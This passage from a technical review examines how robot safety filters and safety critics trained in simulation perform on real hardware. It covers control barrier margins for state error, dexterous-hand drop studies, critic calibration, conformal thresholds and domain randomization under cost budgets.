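If the error has a known limit, the filter can allow for it. Suppose $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of state error, and the error is at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$h(s)\;\ge\;h(\hat s)-L\varepsilon$$

so a filter that requires $h(\hat s)\ge L\varepsilon$ guarantees $h(s)\ge 0$. For the braking robot, a distance error of 5 cm changes $h$ by 5 cm. A speed error of 0.1 m/s at 2 m/s changes the braking distance by about another 5 cm, so the filter has to keep $h(\hat s)$ at 0.10 m or more.

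This protects the robot only at that instant. To remain safe, it must also satisfy the rate condition $dh/dt\ge-\alpha h$ at the true state, and the filter computes $dh/dt$ from the estimate too. For many robots $dh/dt$ has one part that depends on the state alone and another that multiplies the action $a$. Let the first part change by at most $L_1$ per unit of state error, and the multiplier of $a$ by at most $L_2$. The condition then holds at the true state if the filter requires, at the estimated one,

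$$\frac{dh}{dt}(\hat s,a)+\alpha h(\hat s)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\big(L_1+L_2\|a\|+\alpha L\big)$$

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced measurement-robust control barrier functions, which are functions $h$ for which some available action always satisfies such a condition. The condition includes the term with $\|a\|$ because a stronger command turns the same state error into a larger error in the predicted motion. This term makes the filter's calculation slightly harder than a quadratic program, but the problem stays convex and can still be solved reliably.

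With $\alpha=2$ per second and the errors above, the braking robot at full braking satisfies the condition only if $h(\hat s)$ is at least 0.2 m, double the margin for a single instant. Below 0.2 m, no available action satisfies it. The condition is stricter than necessary here because the speed error's effects on the two parts of $dh/dt$ cancel under full braking, but the bound adds them.

Whether the constraint holds depends on the error bound $\varepsilon$. The 2020 paper estimates this bound for a learned perception model from the density of the training data, since the error can be bounded more tightly near many known examples. The paper left tests on a real, unstable robot to future work. An $\varepsilon$ measured in a simulator is accurate for hardware only to the extent that the simulated camera matches the real one.

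### Motion capture against a wrist camera

The October 2026 hand study shows how misleading a simulated camera can be. It used a LEAP hand, a low-cost research model, on an arm that turned it to six orientations, including palm up and palm down. The objects were a knife, a lightbulb, a rubber duck and a wineglass. For each object and orientation, Chuang and colleagues tested four set-ups on the same 50 goals: motion capture or a wrist camera, each with and without the safety filter.

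With motion capture, the constraint on dropping the object transferred well. Without the filter, the hand dropped the object in 0.7 to 2.3 per cent of goals, depending on the object, compared with 3.7 to 9.1 per cent in simulation. This comparison makes the hardware look somewhat better than it is, because the simulated tests varied friction, mass and delay heavily. The filter prevented most of these drops, but the hand reached slightly fewer goals. Since a drop interrupts the work, the filter can still help with the task itself. With it, the hand reached 42.9 goals on average before its first drop, compared with 31.8 without it.

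Chuang and colleagues conclude that the simulated physics was adequate, which makes the depth camera the most likely reason the camera-based policies do worse. The results by object support their conclusion. Each real-world count in the table is out of 300 goals.

| Object | Drops with motion capture, without → with filter | Drops with wrist camera, without → with filter | Simulated drop rate with wrist camera, without → with filter | Goals reached with wrist camera and no filter, simulated → real |
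|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 2 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 6.4% → 3.2% | 93% → 95% |
| Rubber duck | 7 → 2 | 12 → 2 | 10.2% → 3.4% | 87% → 88% |
| Knife | 4 → 1 | 22 → 4 | 4.4% → 2.8% | 90% → 54% |
| Wineglass | 3 → 1 | 51 → 40 | 4.4% → 3.5% | 84% → 50% |

With the wrist camera, the policies for the lightbulb and the duck matched their simulated success rates, while those for the knife and the wineglass fell far short. To find out why, Chuang and colleagues ran the recorded camera images through the policy network, which also estimates the object's position and orientation, and compared those estimates with motion capture. For the lightbulb and the duck, the median errors were within about 1 mm and 1° of those in simulation. For the knife, the estimated orientation was wrong by more than 45° in 22 per cent of real steps, against 5 per cent in simulation. For the wineglass, the figures were 21 and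 0.1 per cent.

Training included plenty of sensor noise, such as jittered and missing pixels, random sticks across the image and small camera shifts, but this evidently did not reproduce whatever made the network misread a real wineglass. An engineer who used the simulation to set the error bound $\varepsilon$ for the glass at 45° would expect the error to exceed it once in a thousand steps, but on the real hand it did so once in five.

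These errors explain the number of drops better than the filter's results. The knife and the wineglass had almost the same share of large orientation errors, but the filter prevented most of the drops on the knife and few on the wineglass. The wineglass's decrease from 51 to 40 is small enough to be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p\approx 0.25$). Chuang and colleagues attribute the wineglass result to the visual gap, and the glass's median position error was also larger on the real hand (16.5 mm) than in simulation (10 mm).

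But the simulations suggest another cause. In simulation, the camera-based filter also cut wineglass drops by only about a fifth, although the simulated images produced almost no large orientation errors. When the simulated filter received the object's pose directly, it cut drops by more than half, from 6.1 to 2.5 per cent. So even depth images like those it was trained on seem to have given the camera-based filter too little information about the glass. The long tail of pose errors probably explains why the real hand dropped the glass in 17 per cent of goals, but not why the filter helped so little. With the knife, the filter prevented a larger share of drops on hardware than in simulation, despite the pose errors.

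### Small corrections against a switch to a fallback

The filter in this study differs from a reachability filter in that it does not wait for a warning. It adds a correction $\delta$ to every action of the task policy. In training it earned

$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,\|\delta\|^2/16}$$

for every step until the object fell, so it learned to keep the object in the hand with corrections as small as possible. The adjustable weight $w$ sets the price of a correction, and the main trials used 0.5.

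In simulation, and only on the rubber duck, Chuang and colleagues compared this residual filter with two learned reachability filters. One switches to a fallback policy, and the other makes the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition. The researchers tried several settings of each, and the table gives those they presented as the closest comparison.

| Filter | Drops, % of goals | Goals reached, % |
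|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 92.1 |
| Residual, $w=0.5$ | 4.5 | 91.3 |
| Reachability, barrier condition | 4.8 | 82.0 |
| Reachability, switch to fallback | 8.2 | 79.3 |

Chuang and colleagues observed that many drops are hard to foresee, because an object in an apparently stable grasp can slip after a barely visible change in a finger's motion. A reachability filter has to detect the danger before it intervenes, whereas the residual filter corrects the grip continuously. State estimation may also matter. A reachability filter needs its critic at run time, so they trained that critic on the noisy observations available to the robot. The residual filter needs a critic only during training, so they could give that critic the simulator's exact state. The comparison used one object and no hardware trials, so it does not settle which type of filter transfers better.

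The residual filter was less useful in situations far from its training. In tasks such as picking up the duck and setting it upright, with only the wrist camera and a larger $w$ of 1.5, the hand succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. It lit a lightbulb by screwing it into a socket in 4 of 5 trials without the filter and 3 of 5 with it. But when the arm swung the hand, which training had not included either, the hand kept hold of the object in 32 of 40 trials without the filter and 38 of 40 with it.

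### An object the robot does not detect

In the camera version of the hand, the task policy and the filter use the same depth image, so a misleading image affects both. The running robot of He and colleagues (2024) had the same weakness. A network converted its depth images into eleven distances, measured in directions spread over a quarter circle in front of the robot. These distances were inputs to both the running policy and the value function that determined when the recovery policy took over.

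He and colleagues trained the network on simulated images with added blur, noise and random gaps to prepare it for a real camera. In ten trials in a dim, narrow corridor, the robot collided once, because the network failed to detect an object. If the network predicts open floor where an obstacle stands, the running policy heads for the obstacle and the value function does not indicate danger. A margin of $L\varepsilon$ does not help, because the distance error can be several metres. One collision is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it does show that a filter cannot catch the failures of a sensor it shares with the task policy. He and colleagues suggest adding cameras around the body, which would also cover the sides and the back.

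### Filters on learned image representations

Some constraints cannot be reduced to distances that a person could check against the scene. For example, it is very hard to write a formula for when an open bag of sweets will spill, but anyone can tell from a photograph that it has. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a safety filter on such judgements. It uses a world model made of two neural networks. One compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and the other predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A person labels recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns a margin $\ell(z)$ from the labels. A learning algorithm then computes the reachability value $V(z)$ by trying out actions inside the world model.

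The world model replaces the simulator. For the bag of sweets, it learned from 1,300 movements of a real Franka arm, most of them random, with 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. The team deliberately trained a task policy to pick the bag up by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills lost only one sweet each. Using no physics engine removes the risk of setting the wrong friction, but the world model can still be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues state that any assurance holds only with respect to the data behind the model and the classifier.

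One test of missing data used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. With recordings of every steering command, the image-based filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter given the exact state. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That mistake is cautious, but missing data could equally hide a danger. The filter for the real bag still worked on bags of other colours and with a black cloth over the table. Those trials replayed a known unsafe movement from the training data, so they tested unfamiliar appearances but not unfamiliar motions.

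A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump from safe to failed at the boundary, which makes $L$ very large there, so a small error in $z$ can flip the classification. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the steepness of the value function has an upper limit proportional to the steepness of the margin. In practice, the values from a classifier stay uniformly high until shortly before the failure, which gives a barrier-function filter little information about how close failure is.

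Training penalised steep slopes in the margin so that it fell gradually, and the critic was also trained on the task policy's own actions. On a real arm, 80 per cent of trials completed the task safely with this filter, compared with 38 per cent with a switching filter. The two filters also intervene in different ways, so the smoother margin accounts for only part of the gain.

A world model can also underestimate risks from properties the camera does not show. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) had a simulated arm slide one block off another onto a third, and varied the block's mass, friction and bounce without giving the robot those values. One task policy failed in 54 per cent of trials both without a filter and with an ordinary latent filter. The ordinary filter averages over the futures the model predicts, so it intervened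 too late when the block slid unusually fast or slowly.

Seo and Bajcsy instead trained the filter against the worst next state within a disturbance bound around the model's prediction. They excluded latent states unlike any in the data. The failure rate fell to 19 per cent in the simulated task, and from 44 to 13 per cent on a real Franka arm.

The accuracy of Seo and Bajcsy's filter depended heavily on the size of the bound. In a test on a simulated car pushed off course by random disturbances, the filter passed 7 per cent of unsafe states as safe. With half the bound it passed 27 per cent, and with double the bound it rejected 73 per cent of safe states. Seo and Bajcsy set the bound from 1,000 recorded runs kept out of training. Those runs came from the same simulated car under the same disturbances, so, as with any measured $\varepsilon$, a scene unlike the recordings can produce errors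 larger than the bound.

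## Why does a safety critic trained in simulation give wrong warnings on hardware?

A safety critic's score sums up how simulated runs ended after passing through similar states. The score is wrong on hardware if real runs from those states end differently, or if the real robot reaches states that no simulated run covered. Engineers' choices of training data, labels and threshold can also make it wrong.

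### How training works

Engineers first fix a policy and run it many times in the simulator. ABS, for example, recorded 200,000 episodes of a robot running among obstacles. Engineers then label each recorded step, either with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or with a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failure states. A label describes only the current state, so training uses a rule called a backup to pass information about failures from each state to the one before it.

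For a critic that estimates the probability of failure, the backup is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[c(s')+(1-c(s'))\,\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $c(s')$ is 1 if $s'$ is a failure. Suppose a robot falls in a tenth of the runs that pass through a stumble, and a slip leads to a stumble half the time and to a safe recovery otherwise. With $\gamma=1$, the slip gets a score of $0.5\times0.1=0.05$.

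With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a fall that is certain to happen in 100 steps scores only 0.37, so even a perfectly trained critic may output a number that is not a probability. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification for Legged Robots*, Ahn, Bang and colleagues (2022) used discounted labels of this kind, giving each piece of a failed run $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps left before the failure, and each piece of a safe run 0.

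For a critic that estimates the worst future margin, the backup is

$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\,V(s')\}$$

At $\gamma=1$ the equation reduces to $V(s)=\min\{\ell(s),V(s')\}$, which is what the engineer wants but has too many solutions. For a robot that stands still, $s'=s$, and every value at or below $\ell(s)$ satisfies the equation, so an estimate that starts too low stays too low. Discounting with $\gamma<1$ pulls the estimate towards the actual margin $\ell(s)$. Each round of updates then multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the equation has only one solution.

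The discount also makes the critic miss distant failures. If the margin is 1 until a failure $n$ steps ahead, where it drops to $-1$, the solution is $V=1-2\gamma^n$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is negative only for failures within 68 steps, or 1.4 s at 50 steps a second. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is negative only within 6 steps. Training therefore often raises $\gamma$ gradually towards 1.

### From a score to an intervention

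The robot switches to its fallback policy when $Q$ rises above a threshold $\varepsilon$, or when $V$ drops below a small margin $\delta$ that allows for the critic's errors. Earlier warnings generally mean more false alarms. *SafeFall* (2025) compared humanoid fall predictors trained with different rules for which moments before a fall counted as falling. One gave 0.18 s of warning and misclassified 0.35 per cent of stable states. Another gave 1.22 s of warning and misclassified 4.1 per cent, which at 50 checks a second is about two false alarms a second.

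The ABS value network scores whether the running policy will reach its goal without a collision. Its sign is the reverse of the one used above, so higher values mean more danger:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\gamma\max\{\zeta(s),\min\{g(s),V(s')\}\}+(1-\gamma)\max\{g(s),\zeta(s)\}$$

Here $\zeta$ is positive in a collision and $g$ is zero or negative at the goal. The discount makes this critic more cautious, because a run cut short before the goal counts as a failure. He et al. set $\gamma$ to 0.999999, so the effect is slight. When $V$ reaches $-0.05$, the robot searches for a velocity command that brings $V$ back below that threshold, and the recovery policy follows the command. An error in the critic can therefore make the robot intervene at the wrong time and choose the wrong command.

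He et al. tested two design choices in simulation. A plain collision label jumps from $-1$ to 1 at impact, while their softened label rises in steps over the ten time steps before impact.

| Simulated setting | Collisions, % of episodes | Goals reached, % |
|---|---|---|
| Running policy without a shield | 21.7 | 77.3 |
| Shield, plain labels | 14.7 | 81.7 |
| Shield, softened labels, threshold −0.001 | 5.0 | 78.0 |
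| Shield, softened labels, threshold −0.01 | 5.8 | 78.1 |
| Shield, softened labels, threshold −0.05 | 5.7 | 79.1 |
| Shield, softened labels, threshold −0.1 | 4.3 | 75.8 |

With plain labels, the network failed to indicate collisions at the sides of obstacles. The softened labels cut collisions by more than half, but runs were slower and more episodes ran out of time. This probably applies to hardware too, since a critic that is wrong in its own simulator is unlikely to be right on the robot.

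Moving the threshold changed the results no more than the variation between training runs, but the threshold may still matter on hardware. The network's output lies between −1 and 1, and the thresholds tested span only a twentieth of that range. If few simulated states score between −0.1 and −0.001, moving the threshold between those values changes few decisions. On a slippery real floor, a state that leads to a collision might score −0.6, and the critic would miss it at all four thresholds. Errors of that size would be consistent with the late interventions on the oiled tarp.

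### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar outcomes

A network produces a score for any input, including states unlike anything in its training data. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) worked with a fall predictor for Digit, a two-legged robot. The predictor's training data came from pushes to the centre of the robot's back, and its inputs described only forward and backward motion. They did not expect it to work well for pushes from the side, and they developed a second predictor for pushes from more directions.

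Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, reduced this error by training their critic on states that the hardware does reach. The critic estimates whether a humanoid can come to a safe stand if someone presses the emergency stop now. They started the simulated stops from states logged on the real robot. Only the stop itself was simulated, and they varied the simulator's physics to allow for possible differences from a real stop.

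The real failure rate can also differ from the simulated one in states that the training data covered well. A robot leaning forward at 1 m/s may recover 95 times in 100 on the simulated floor but 80 on a real one. A test for unfamiliar inputs does not catch this, because the input is familiar. Ahn and colleagues trained a critic on a simulated four-legged robot with links made 20 per cent lighter and joint friction removed, and used the unaltered simulated robot as a stand-in for the real one. In one group of similar states, the estimated chance of staying safe was 70 per cent after training and 50 per cent after the first update with data from the stand-in.

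### A critic describes one policy

A critic's score depends on the policy that acts next, so a critic trained on one policy can give wrong scores for another. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) used one policy for walking and a protective policy for staying upright. The protective policy's value function overestimated safety because it rated a state as safe if the protective policy could keep the robot upright from there, even though one more step by the walking policy might make the robot fall. They trained a new estimator that assumes the walking policy takes one step before the protective policy takes over. It raised the task score by 57 and 20 per cent on two less stable simulated robots, and by 3 per cent or less on two more stable ones.

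Critics for large neural networks that control arms depend just as strongly on the policy that generated their training data. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, trained a critic to predict when an action would break a force limit in simulation, and blocked actions it scored as likely to do so. They aimed to keep violations to at most 5 per cent of executed actions. They met this target in 86 per cent of repeated tests with the policy that had generated the training data, but in only 42 per cent when they applied the same critic to a different policy.

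Moving to hardware can have a similar effect even if the policy's network weights stay the same. Weaker or slower motors turn the policy's commands into movements that differ from the simulated ones the critic learned from.

### Few failures to learn from

A good policy rarely fails, so the critic learns little about the boundary between safe and unsafe from most recorded states. Sun and colleagues also point out that their labels are hard to collect in large numbers, because each one requires running a complete emergency stop. They concentrated new samples on the states where the current critic made its largest errors.

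Another common remedy is to count each failure several times. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, repeated the failed runs in their data until they matched the successful ones in number. This can help a critic to rank states, but it changes the meaning of the score. If one run in ten fails and each failure counts nine times, a state with a true risk of 10 per cent gets a score of

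$$\frac{9\times0.1}{9\times0.1+0.9}=0.5$$

Weighting the labels causes this distortion, but sampling more states near the boundary does not. Sun and colleagues did both, so their critic's output may differ from the probability of a safe stop that they set out to estimate.

### Inputs that exist only in simulation

A simulator can supply quantities that no sensor on the robot measures, and some inputs mean something different on hardware. Liu and colleagues trained one of their failure forecasters with the number of elapsed control steps as an input. The real controller ran at a different rate, so the same count corresponded to a different point in the task, and they could not use that forecaster on the robot.

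Another of their forecasters did transfer. The robot had to fit a wrench onto a nut, and a warning made it lift the wrench and try again. The policy and the forecaster took the wrench's position relative to the nut as input, which a camera system could supply on hardware. In real trials, the robot succeeded in 139 of 150 attempts without the forecaster and 148 of 150 with it. A simple rule based on elapsed time reached 145. The learned forecaster's main benefit was fewer unnecessary retries. A false alarm wastes only a few seconds in this task, so it does far less harm than it would on a running robot or a humanoid.

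Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, had to replace several signals to run a critic on the Unitree G1. They pushed the robot in one task and threw a light ball at it in the other. Contact signals were missing, so they counted the ball as a hit whenever it came within 0.3 m. Motion capture tracked only the ball and the robot's base, so this rule could count a near miss as a hit or overlook a ball that struck an outstretched hand. They also defined loss of balance by tilt alone, whereas the simulated label included height.

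An ordinary backup looks one step ahead, so information about a failure reaches earlier states slowly and accumulates errors. Chen and colleagues instead train the critic with a backup that takes the worst margin over a random stretch of the recorded run before using the network's own estimate. The stretch averages $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, which is 100 steps at $\lambda=0.99$ and 2 at $\lambda=0.5$. The table gives the share of unsafe states that each critic scored as safe, counting a state as unsafe if the run later broke the limit.

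| Critic | Pushes, simulated → real | Thrown balls, simulated → real |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.99$ | 0.2% → 20.3% | 6.1% → 30.5% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 31.9% → 18.8% | 48.0% → 48.4% |
| One-step discounted backup | 49.3% → 45.2% | 60.5% → 72.2% |
| Fitted directly to the outcomes of whole runs | 0.1% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 23.2% |

At $\lambda=0.99$, the critic's warnings covered at least 99 per cent of the possible warning time in simulation. On hardware they covered 81 per cent for pushes and 74 per cent for balls. The simulated and real critics also differ in the number of robot joints, the inputs and the labels, so the table does not isolate the sim-to-real gap. But the backup probably did not cause most of the drop, because the critic fitted directly to whole runs lost about as much coverage.

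The critics also ranked differently on hardware. With pushes, the critic with $\lambda=0.5$ was far behind in simulation but slightly ahead on the robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real joint and orientation signals were too noisy for long predictions, whereas motion capture made the ball's path smooth and predictable. Choosing a critic by its simulated score would not have improved results on the robot in the push task.

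The critics only scored recorded runs and never intervened. The hardware results also leave out the false-alarm rate, so they do not show how often such a critic would stop a robot that was in no danger.

### A calibration example

Suppose an engineer collects 200 states on a real robot, each from a separate run, to which the critic gave a 5 per cent risk of failure. If the critic were calibrated, about 10 of those runs would fail. In fact 30 do, a rate of 15 per cent. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a million times, so the critic is wrong about these states. Suppose the engineer then checks other scores and finds the same pattern:

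| Critic's score | States | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 3% | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| 5% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 10% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The robot's owner accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent, so the filter intervenes only when the critic's score is above 10 per cent. On hardware the real risk is three times the score, so the filter lets through states with a risk of up to 30 per cent. Because the real risk still rises with the score, the engineer can lower the threshold to 3 per cent, and the filter will again allow only states with a risk below 10 per cent. It will interrupt the robot more often, but mostly in dangerous states. A score of 5 per cent will still mean a real risk of 15 per cent unless the engineer also multiplies the scores by three.

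Suppose that, of the 200 states scored at 5 per cent, 100 were on carpet and led to 2 failures, while 100 were on polished tile and led to 28. The critic has no input that distinguishes the floors, so no threshold can separate the two groups. The filter either allows all 30 failures or interrupts 98 runs on carpet that would have gone well.

A critic can also rank the groups in the wrong order. Suppose it scores the tile states at 4 per cent, because the feet move more smoothly there, and the carpet states at 6 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent then stops every run on carpet and none on tile, which prevents at most 2 of the 30 failures. Only a threshold below 4 per cent catches the other 28, but it stops every run. The engineer can fix this critic only by retraining it or giving it an input that depends on the floor.

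Singh and colleagues found that disagreement between candidate actions, which earlier work had used as a sign of danger, had almost no correlation with force violations in their system. The system generated the candidates by adding random noise to one action, and the disagreement between them had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise. When the researchers calibrated a threshold on this score, they met the 5 per cent target in only 12 per cent of repeated tests.

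### The first critics, and a threshold found by falling twice

Around 2020, several groups developed safety critics that learn to estimate the risk of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues used the estimate to rule out risky actions, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* biased it towards overestimating danger. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a separate recovery policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high. In later work, He and colleagues objected that designs with a separate backup policy assume it can restore safety but don't train it to satisfy the critic. In ABS, the critic chooses the command that the recovery policy follows.

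Yu and colleagues retune the safety thresholds for an environment unlike the one used for training. Their robot uses two thresholds because with one it kept switching back and forth between the policies. It switches to the protective policy when the safety score drops below the lower threshold, and back to walking when the score rises above the upper one. In the new environment, both thresholds start at their most cautious setting. The algorithm reduces the lower threshold in small steps until the robot falls, then reduces the upper one until it falls again, and keeps the settings with the best task score.

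The method by Yu and colleagues limits the search to two falls. Bayesian optimization found settings that scored 10 to 26 per cent higher on the task, but took 7 to 10 falls. Yu and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. They moved three robots from one simulator to another and added delay. The fourth robot, a quadruped, stayed in the same simulator but had to climb steps with limited motor power.

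The method depends on a protective policy that transfers better than the walking policy. This held in tests on three robots, where the protective policy kept the robot safe for 75 to 100 per cent of the maximum run length and the walking policy for 15 to 30 per cent. The search also relies on very few trials, so it can miss unsafe settings. A setting that makes the robot fall in one run out of ten has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single trial.

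### Recalibration on hardware data

To recalibrate a critic, engineers need to know how real runs would end without intervention, but a working safety filter intervenes before they can find out. When Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed the real Digit robot 14 times, the predictor warned of a fall 7 times, and each warning started the recovery controller. They could not tell whether the robot would have fallen without it, so the false-alarm rate on hardware remains unknown. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring runs in which the critic could not intervene, which is practical only when it is acceptable for the robot to fall.

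A small amount of real data can be used to correct the simulated estimate rather than replace it. Ahn and colleagues compare each new run with a simulation of the same run. When the two differ in safety, they give the simulated data less weight, and the estimate moves towards the new data as more are collected. In a separate simulated reaching task, their critic correctly classified 95.2 per cent of safe targets and 98.7 per cent of unsafe ones.

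Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a stated error rate, even if the critic's scores are not probabilities. Suppose an engineer has $n$ states from separate runs that ended in failure, and wants to miss at most a share $\alpha$ of such states. The engineer sorts them by danger score and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, with

$$k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$$

With 99 failures and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 5. A new failing state from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it falls below the threshold at most 5 times in 100. With fewer than 19 failures, $k$ is 0 and the filter would always have to warn. If the critic ranks states badly, the threshold is still valid but so low that the robot hardly moves.

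Liu and colleagues point out that conformal methods assume the robot will work under the conditions that produced the calibration data, but friction and deformation differ between simulation and hardware. If a threshold is calibrated on simulated falls, its error rate therefore applies only to simulated falls. Calibrating it for the real robot requires real failures, and 99 falls could destroy a humanoid.

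A margin critic may need fewer failures for calibration, because every run yields an error to calibrate on, including runs that end safely. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) picks one random state per run, has the safe policy take over from there, and compares the worst margin reached with the margin the critic predicted. Engineers could do the same on hardware, although errors measured mostly in safe runs may understate those close to a failure. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching rule during operation and reports fewer unsafe actions than with fixed thresholds.

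The guarantee must also apply to the right quantity. Singh and colleagues aim to limit the share of executed actions that violate a force limit, but their calibration rule divides the number of violations by all decisions, including those where the robot did not act. If the robot executes 78 of 100 proposed actions and 5 of the 78 are violations, the rule gives a rate of 5 per cent, but the rate among executed actions is 6.4 per cent. The rule therefore does not support the guarantee they state. The method still helped in simulation, where it cut violations from 8.6 to 3.1 per cent of executed actions. With more action noise than the calibration had covered, the rate was 8.7 per cent.

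A calibrated threshold is of little use if the safety labels are wrong. Singh and colleagues first counted any force above 50 N as a violation, which made 92 per cent of the expert demonstrations of handling a packet of butter unsafe. They then set a separate limit for each object, 10 N above the force that 99 per cent of its demonstrations stayed under, with a minimum of 50 N. The measured violation rate fell from 45 to 8.6 per cent, although the robot's behaviour had not changed.

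The new limit for butter was 260 N, about the weight of 26 kg. Picking up butter takes far less force, so the figure probably reflects how the simulator computes contact. On a real arm, a limit of 260 N could allow the robot to crush the packet, and a critic trained on that label would give no warning. Singh and colleagues call the transfer of these limits to real robots the central open question. Engineers could measure the limits again with a force sensor during demonstrations on the real arm, which do not require the robot to fail. In simulation, 25 demonstrations per object gave limits close to those from 50.

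## Does domain randomization keep constraints satisfied, or only average performance?

Engineers rarely know the exact friction, mass and motor strength of the robot they are training for. Domain randomization addresses this by training one policy to control many simulated robots. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws physical parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $\mu$ that the engineers chose. The policies for the running quadruped and the robot hand in the earlier sections were both trained this way.

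### A budget averaged over simulated robots

Under a cost limit, the training problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]\le d$$

where $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the expected total reward and cost on simulated robot $\xi$. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such training judges a policy by its average over the whole family of simulated systems, whatever it does in a single one. For reward, an average is often good enough. A constraint has to hold on the one robot that the owner has.

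Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 5 on 90 per cent of the simulated robots and 100 on the other 10 per cent, which have slippery feet. The average is $0.9\times5+0.1\times100=14.5$, well within a budget of 25. If the real robot slips like the 10 per cent, its expected cost is 100, four times the budget. The training algorithm checks only the average, so the constraint does not make it reduce this cost. The cost on the slippery robots could rise to 205 before the average reached 25.

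The result also depends on what share of the robots the engineers make slippery. At 20 per cent, the average is 24 and the same policy still passes, but above 21 per cent the average exceeds the budget and the policy has to change. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the average, which here would reveal the figure of 100 for slippery robots.

### A violation with almost perfect simulators

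Averaging is one problem, but a policy can also be unsafe even when every simulator is nearly right. An example by As and colleagues, who proposed the training method SPiDR, shows this with three states and two actions. The robot takes one action in the start state and then stays forever in one of the two other states. One of them brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other brings neither.

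| Action | Chance of the costly state in every simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ |

The budget equals the simulated cost of action 1, so training picks action 1, which earns more reward than action 2 and just meets the budget. In reality, action 1 exceeds the budget, and only action 2 would have been safe. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the budget is 50.49 and the real cost of action 1 is 51.48.

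The violation shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but remains however small $\varepsilon$ is. It occurs because training uses up the whole budget, as reward maximization tends to do whenever risky behaviour increases reward, which leaves no safety margin if the simulator is even slightly optimistic. Averaging does not contribute, since the simulators in the example are all identical. An overrun of 2 per cent would rarely matter on a robot, so the practical question is how large the overrun can get.

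### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

As and colleagues prove an upper limit:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi,\,p_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost, which training keeps below $d$. The Wasserstein distance $D_W$ measures how far, on average, one would have to move the next states that simulator $\hat p_\xi$ predicts to match those that the real robot would reach. The expectation is over the simulators and the states and actions that the policy visits in them, so it excludes errors in manoeuvres that the policy never performs.

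$L$ is the greatest rate at which the expected future cost changes with the state. If being 1 cm closer to a wall adds 0.5 to that cost, $L$ is at least 50 per metre. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is large, 99 at $\gamma=0.99$, because a small error can recur at every step and each recurrence affects everything that follows.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=10$ and an average discrepancy of 0.01, the second term is 9.9. A policy with a simulated cost of 14.5 then has a real cost of at most 24.4, within the budget of 25. If the discrepancy is 0.02, the bound rises to 34.3 and no longer guarantees that the robot stays within budget. For the real cost to reach 100, as it does with the slippery robot, the average discrepancy would have to be at least 0.086. In the three-state example, the bound is exact, with a second term of 0.99.

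Engineers can't calculate the bound for a real robot without real data, because both $L$ and $D_W$ depend on the real dynamics. $L$ may be infinite if the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, because two almost identical states can then have very different futures. Random noise in the motion smooths the jump, but $L$ can stay very large near the boundary. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining how violations happen than for predicting their size.

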